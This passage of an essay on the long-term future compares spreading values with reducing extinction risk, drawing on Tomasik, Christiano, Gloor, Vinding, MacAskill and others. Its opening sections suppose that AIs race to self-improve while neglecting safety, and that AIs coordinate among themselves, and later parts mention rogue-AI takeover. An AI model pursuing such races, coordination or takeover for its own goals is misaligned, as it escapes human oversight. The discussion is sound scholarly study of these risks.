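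He compares competition between such AIs to an arms race in which each country neglects safety for fear that the other will win. AIs may be more reckless than countries because their goals can differ more. As an invented example, suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it checks every change and a 50 per cent chance if it rushes, but rushing may corrupt its goals, and it places no value on a victory by its corrupted self. If it also places no value on its rival's victory, it should rush as long as the risk of corruption is below 40 per cent. If it thinks its rival's victory would be nine-tenths as good as its own, it should rush only if the risk is below 4 per cent. Competitors with similar values therefore have more reason to be careful. Oesterheld adds that AIs may also be better than humans at negotiating a way out of the race.

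Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that such a race would start. A more capable successor could be as dangerous to the AI that creates it as advanced AI could be to humans, so an AI that sees the danger and can't control its successor has a reason not to build one. Salib argues that AIs that wanted to avoid self-improvement could also work together to resist it. The argument works best if every serious competitor cares what its successors will want. One that didn't care could gain an advantage while the others held back, unless they could detect and stop it.

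### Does selection remove altruism?

Tomasik thinks cooperation between powerful agents will probably survive, since it helps them succeed. He is less sure about compassion for beings that can't return a favour, such as animals. He discusses Christiano's 2013 argument that selection need not favour selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to acquire and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, so the altruist can compete just as hard and do good later.

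On this view, altruists have often lost because evolution produced creatures that act on short-term drives. Those that liked helping others helped straight away, while those that liked power accumulated it. Agents able to plan for the distant future would all see that power is useful, whatever their goals. Selection would then favour patience. Investors who wait earn more, and people who care about the government of the next century will put their political effort into shaping it rather than winning today's disputes.

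Tomasik accepts that strategic altruists who focus on the far future might remain competitive, so selection need not eliminate pure altruism. But he expects it to remove much of today's altruism, which comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution rather than from long-range plans. He expects the remaining altruists to be a minority among strategic agents with other aims. He also doubts that patience would give altruists much advantage over shrewd egoists, since rich egoists will invest in AI companies too, and an egoist who expected to live for billions of years would care about the distant future as much as any altruist. He generally distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, and his starting guess is that the balance of egoism and altruism will roughly resemble that among today's elites.

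Patience has another drawback for altruists, because someone who is suffering now can't wait. An altruist who gives away 1 per cent of her capital every year will have about 37 per cent as much after a century as if she had given nothing. If she never gives anything, she remains competitive but does no good. The argument works only if it eventually becomes safe to stop accumulating, and under unlimited competition that may never happen.

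In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge is more hopeful about what competition produces. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has displaced the rest, because when one does well, others evolve to counter it. Millidge argues that human kindness also came out of competition, since people who work together can defeat people who don't. A society of many AIs might develop similar values for the same reason.

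Millidge attaches conditions, however. The agents must be roughly equal in power, have something to gain from trade, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and be able to communicate. They must also be unable to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them, or they would not need general rules such as "don't steal". Very capable AIs might not meet that last condition. Even if they did, the argument covers only agents that can reward or punish one another. It explains why the strong might treat each other decently, but not why they would care about a creature that has nothing to offer them.

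### What would end the competition?

Assadi calls the outcome of unchecked competition an "evolutionary future", in which rivalry moves the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming.

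Three things might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate to the same end without a government over them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

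P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't propose figures. If each factor were 50 per cent, the minimum would be 12.5 per cent. For the minimum to be 1 per cent, three equal factors would each have to be about 22 per cent, so anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be quite confident about at least some of the three. The true probability could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might not last, or might fail to control the competition beneath it.

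People sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the system themselves. Technology could extend such arrangements, for example through reliable lie detection or robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. It could also help cheats. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about a fictional disarmament treaty, whose winner wrote innocent-looking inspection software that would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead.

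Coordination also requires that all the parties prefer a deal to a fight. A utilitarian and a machine that wants paperclips could agree not to burn up galaxies in a race to claim them, since both want to use the galaxies for something afterwards. In a 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, Joe Carlsmith described "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so they would lack this reason to make a deal.

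Such agents are a problem for Christiano's picture of the patient altruist, which assumes that an agent with good values can adopt any strategy its rivals use. An altruist may be unable to burn a galaxy for a slightly faster start towards the next one without destroying what it cares about. Carlsmith also gave the examples of agents that refuse to lie or that have fragile humans to protect. Agents that don't mind value drift save the resources that others spend on preventing it. Preserving goals is then itself a handicap, and competition would tend to favour agents that don't try to do it.

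Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts, and found this frightening because the restraint could become tyranny. One reader replied that there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that space favours defence, so leaving locusts entirely unchecked might reduce the future's value by only about a fifth. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people were about this. Assadi offers some support for the reader's view by noting that, in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

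A defensive advantage that arrived so late would protect whichever agents had survived until then. Even if the advantage came early, the first agents to reach a galaxy could keep it, which would reward agents that set off without first considering their values.

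## What follows for spreading values and reducing suffering

People who care about the far future can work to ensure that humanity survives, or they can try to change what future people will value. In an April 2013 essay, Tomasik argued that changing values is often the better use of effort.

Tomasik gives the example of Bob, a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find this idea pointless or even horrifying. Bob values a universe full of utilitronium at 1 and an empty one at 0. Tomasik also counts a universe filled with other things as 0, because it is worth so little to Bob by comparison. Let P be the chance that humans colonize space, N the number of people competing to shape the future, and U the number of those who want utilitronium. If every competitor has an equal chance of deciding the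 outcome, or gets an equal share of the resources, the future is worth P · U/N to Bob.

Bob can work against extinction and raise P by X per cent, or win converts and raise U by Y per cent. His gains are:

Extinction work: X% · P · U/N

Values spreading: Y% · P · U/N

Everything cancels except X and Y. X is the proportional rise in P, though Tomasik loosely describes it as a cut in extinction risk. He guesses that a multi-million-dollar organization would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1 per cent, but could plausibly achieve a Y of 1, 5 or 10 per cent. If X is 0.1 per cent and Y is 5 per cent, spreading values does 50 times as much good by Bob's standards as reducing extinction risk.

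This advantage exists because Bob's values are rare. If 50 million of 500 million competitors already wanted utilitronium, 50,000 converts would raise U by only 0.1 per cent, and the two kinds of work would be equally good. The advantage also depends on Bob seeing almost no value in ordinary futures. Suppose one competitor in a hundred shares some ideal, and its supporters think an ordinary human future would be half as good as the ideal one. With the same X and Y, preventing extinction would then be about twice as good as winning converts.

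### How long new support has to last

Tomasik considered the objection that values are too fleeting for spreading them to work. He agreed that our values will very likely be lost to "entropy or Darwinian forces beyond our control", but he saw some chance that a singleton would form within the next few centuries and lock values in. A singleton might not even be necessary if regions of space are far enough apart for each to follow its own values without being conquered. He suggested treating a failure to lock in human values as a form of extinction, which would make it part of P.

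This takes account of the probability of lock-in, but not of its date. The formula can be extended to include both, although Tomasik doesn't do so himself. Let L be the chance that lock-in eventually happens, and r the fraction of Bob's gain in support that lasts until then:

Extinction work: X% · P · L · U/N

Values spreading: r · Y% · P · L · U/N

L appears on both lines, so the probability of lock-in doesn't affect the comparison. But r reduces only the benefit of spreading values. With an X of 0.1 per cent and a Y of 5 per cent, the two kinds of work are equally good when r is 2 per cent. If 90 per cent of the gain survives each century, r takes about 37 centuries to fall to that level. Spreading values would be about 17 times as good as extinction work if lock-in came in a thousand years, but extinction work would be about 750 times as good if lock-in came in ten thousand.

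The break-even point depends heavily on how much of the gain survives each century. It is about 39,000 years away if 99 per cent survives, but less than 600 years away if half does.

Here r measures how well the gain lasts compared with the support that existed anyway. If a new ideology replaced old and new supporters alike, U would shrink on both lines and r would stay the same. Both kinds of work would then be almost worthless to Bob, and whatever small value he saw in other futures would make preventing extinction the better choice. But r is lower if opinion tends to return to its old level after a campaign shifts it.

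Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* discusses several ways this could happen. A campaign can provoke a backlash, as the Westboro Baptist Church's preaching against gay people may have done. Technology may also matter more than persuasion. Slavery, for example, may have ended because industrialization made slaves unnecessary. But Baumann also points to democracy, feminism and anti-racism, which spread at least partly through advocacy. These cases are good evidence that values can change a lot and stay changed for some time. They are too recent, though, to show whether 90 or 99 per cent of a gain survives each century, and the break-even date depends on that difference.

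The gain could also grow, since converts may recruit others. Christiano is much less hopeful. He guessed that persuading another 10 per cent of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1 per cent better through its effect on future values. If we read this as an r of 10 per cent at most, then on Tomasik's figures spreading values would still be up to five times as good as extinction work. So pessimism about how well values last doesn't make extinction work the better choice unless that pessimism is very strong or lock-in is very distant.

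### Rival campaigns and compromise

Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, calls it far-fetched to think that people can change long-term values, but his main objection is that doing so would not be particularly desirable even if they could. As Baumann summarizes the argument, spreading values is often a zero-sum game. If one group campaigns for its values, others will campaign for opposing ones, and they will all have spent their money without changing anything. Tomasik's formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that nobody responds to Bob.

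Tomasik resisted the argument at first, then added a note to his essay conceding much of it. He now disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. He still welcomes attempts to help people discover what they really care about through arguments and thought experiments. He thinks pure self-promotion wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

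Tomasik (2013) describes the alternative in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. In his example, animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats, while deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are. The two sides are racing to build the first AGI, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything. If total victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat is worth 0, each can expect 50. But suppose they agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. Each side might value this outcome at 60 and would get it without gambling.

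Recruitment still matters under such bargains. Their terms depend on how likely each side would be to win a fight, so a group with more supporters can expect a better deal. The bargains also face the problem of goal preservation. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide up space would be before the first probes leave, but a deal made then would have to bind minds that go on learning and changing for billions of years. He thinks goals might inevitably diverge between galaxies that are out of contact with one another, which could eventually lead to conflict.

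Baumann replies to Christiano that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to make total welfare as low as possible. Widening people's moral concern may do others little harm, especially if the converts would otherwise have been egoists. This works better for values that few people would find threatening, such as opposition to cruelty to digital minds, than for values that many would fight, such as a wish to turn the universe into utilitronium.

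Michael Dickens, who had once agreed that spreading values was the most important intervention, later favoured work on preventing extinction for other reasons. He found no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics, but objected that its inputs come from intuition. He thought values were already improving and work on them could wait, while civilization had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of collapsing in the next hundred years. People with very different values can also agree on preventing a collapse. He accepted that an early lock-in would make work on values urgent, but thought extinction considerably more likely than a lock-in of bad values that left humans alive. When a commenter suggested that AI under human control would probably serve the values of particular groups, he conceded that he hadn't considered this especially likely.

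Dickens's optimism relies on the kind of trend that Tomasik warns against in his story about mammals' tails. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organization Forethought, gives another reason for doubt. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. People may disagree sharply once they have plenty of all three and must decide what to use them for.

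### Would lasting values mean less suffering?

Bob would want goal preservation, because without it there is little chance of utilitronium. Tomasik doesn't share Bob's values, and he has written that he doesn't know whether he wants goal preservation. He is unsure whether a future directed by humans would contain more suffering than a more alien one.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate does not count any increase in happiness. His main reason is scale. Life on planets uses a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off. A civilization that captured more of it could run vastly more computations, and total suffering would probably rise unless very few of those computations involved suffering.

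Human values might not prevent this, and some might make it worse. People who love nature might take wild animals to other planets or simulate them in huge numbers, and most of those animals would die painfully soon after birth. Others might use learning programs that suffer, which Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines", because they are profitable. Many people also think more life is good in itself. A civilization that preserved today's human values could preserve these motives along with compassion.

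Tomasik thinks some AIs with alien values would cause significantly more suffering than one with humane goals, while others would cause less. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still need science, factories and many machines to run them, and some of these machines might suffer without anyone caring. But it would not aim to fill planets with wildlife. Humans might also be more likely to create minds like their own, and therefore minds that can suffer.

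He compares colonization by humans and by extraterrestrials with some simple arithmetic, which can be adapted to this question. Suppose that a future shaped by human values contains 0.5 units of suffering and one shaped by alien values contains H units. If Q is the chance that human values lose control, the expected suffering is

Q · H + (1 − Q) · 0.5

Efforts to preserve human values lower Q. If H is 1, reducing Q from 50 to 40 per cent lowers expected suffering from 0.75 to 0.70. If H is 0.2, the same reduction raises expected suffering from 0.35 to 0.38. So these efforts reduce expected suffering only if alien futures contain more suffering than human ones, and nobody has good evidence about whether they do.

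One reason to favour human values is that even a little compassion may prevent a lot of suffering. Baumann notes that most societies care fairly little about farm animals, yet welfare laws and stunning before slaughter prevent a large part of their suffering. A human civilization with a small compassionate minority might adopt similar measures, which require little sacrifice, on a much larger scale, while an alien civilization might have nobody to propose them. This argument assumes that the minority keeps some influence, which it might not if one ruler's values were locked in.

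Tomasik is gloomier about the third possibility, unending competition. He argues that pain evolved because it helps animals learn, and that it seems important for learning quickly. Competing minds would be under pressure to learn as fast as they could. They might also simulate battles against their rivals in great detail, perhaps with simulated soldiers who could suffer. Ending competition would ease this pressure and reduce the waste of conflict, so he would be more hopeful about a future without it. But he doesn't think it would end suffering, because a unified civilization might still use painful methods of learning, or run simulations of evolution that repeated the misery of Earth's past.

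Tomasik therefore only modestly prefers an end to competition, and his preference depends on what would follow, because a permanent regime that simulated nature on a vast scale could be worse than continued competition.

Tomasik expects others to colonize space even if people who want to reduce suffering object, and he fears that opposing colonization would turn people against the cause. He therefore recommends accepting the colonizers' plans in return for safeguards against suffering, rather than trying to stop them, and working to make the future more humane if colonization happens. Someone can follow this advice without deciding whether human values ought to last, but how much good it does in the long run still depends on whether the safeguards last.

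### Gloor and Vinding on whether AI should come first

People who want to reduce suffering can disagree about goal preservation, and so about where to direct their efforts. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor argues that the goals of a superintelligent AI would plausibly be much more stable than the values of human leaders or of any constitution, and that such an AI might stay in control for millions or billions of years. Without such an AI, he argues, the good that people achieve in the coming decades will "dilute" as societies change or collapse. He therefore thinks altruists should concentrate on futures in which AI plays an important role. In the extended formula, he expects r to be close to 1 for any value that reaches the AI's goals and close to 0 for most others.

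Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that anyone will build a system that serves one goal so faithfully. He discusses Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot that gathers resources to play better chess. Vinding argues that such a robot would need a huge range of tools and skills, and that many of its parts would have the subgoal of keeping the whole system running. If playing chess ever threatened that, these parts might override the original goal. Vinding also cites Hanson's argument about competition among AIs.

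To show how such doubts compound, he breaks Gloor's case into eight steps and multiplies illustrative probabilities for each. Figures between 93 and 99 per cent, which he attributes to Gloor, give an overall probability of about 77 per cent. His own much lower figures give about 4 in 100 million. If every step had a probability of 75 per cent, the overall probability would be 10 per cent, and at 50 per cent it would be 0.4 per cent.

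The calculation is a fair warning against long chains of likely-sounding claims, but it covers only one route to the conclusion. A group of AIs might lock in shared goals without any single system dominating, which would also give Gloor a reason to focus on AI. Even a 0.4 per cent chance could justify that focus if influence over such an AI mattered thousands of times more than other work. The general-purpose systems built since Vinding wrote have weakened his doubts about how capable machines would become. His doubt that a capable system would serve a single fixed goal is harder to test and matters more here.

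Gloor and Vinding disagree less about what to do. Gloor proposes raising awareness of suffering-focused ethics, of discrimination against animals and of minds very unlike ours, which he says may have the most impact among people likely to control an AI's goals. Vinding agrees with nearly all of his proposals. He thinks promoting concern for suffering becomes even more important if humans, rather than a rogue AI, settle space, which he considers more likely. Their dispute therefore mainly affects whom to persuade. If Gloor is right about goal preservation, persuading a few hundred people at AI companies might matter more than persuading millions elsewhere, whereas it makes more sense to spread these values widely if Vinding is right, so that they have some influence whoever ends up in charge.

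### If lock-in comes this century

Recent work from Forethought argues that the critical moment may be near. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by William MacAskill, responds to the worry that every effect of our actions except preventing extinction will "wash out" over time. An effect escapes this worry only if it lasts about as long as extinction would, we can at least partly predict whether it will be good or bad, and it is path-dependent, meaning that a different choice now would have led to a different result.

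In a summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), MacAskill lists mechanisms he thinks are fairly likely to arrive within our lifetimes, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He isn't very confident that such events will occur, but he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, will start within ten years. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the outcome would depend heavily on who claimed each one first, even if the owners later traded some of them.

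Even a small chance of early lock-in would strengthen the case for spreading values. Suppose that lock-in, if it happens at all, comes after either one century or a hundred centuries, and that 90 per cent of any new support survives each century. On Tomasik's figures for X and Y, spreading values is better than extinction work if the chance of lock-in after one century exceeds about 2.2 per cent. Nearly all the value of spreading values comes from the early case, because almost none of the new support would survive until the later date.

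*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a comparison much like Tomasik's, but without assuming that the values are rare. It separates the benefit of making survival more likely from the benefit of improving the future if we survive, and shows that the two can conflict. In one example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0, but would also make the future 5 per cent worse at all later times by locking in authoritarian control. If surviving without that government is worth 1, creating it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

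The paper also suggests delaying lock-in, for example through international agreements that slow the development of AGI or treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Delay gives people more time to reflect and find mistakes in their values, but it also leaves more time for drift to erode whatever campaigners have achieved. Someone certain of their values might prefer an early lock-in if their side was likely to win, while someone less certain has more reason to wait.

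If MacAskill is right about the timing, he answers Tomasik's worry that values will drift for thousands of years before anyone can lock them in. He also meets part of the burden of proof Tomasik places on people who think our time is special, because he names mechanisms that no earlier generation had. Secure borders in space would protect against some of the wars and revolutions that Tomasik expects to upset the distribution of power.

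The argument is a weaker answer to Tomasik's doubts about competition. Hanson noted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that lock-in could come from competition rather than a takeover. Spreading values beforehand clearly helps only if lock-in comes from a takeover. If competition would select the same values whatever anyone did today, those values would be permanent, but campaigning would have no lasting effect on them.

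Secure ownership also doesn't guarantee stable goals. A group could hold its star systems for a billion years and still lose its original values through errors in self-improvement or the slow mutation that worries Tomasik most. Locking in human values early would leave his other question open, since it might preserve indifference to suffering as firmly as compassion.
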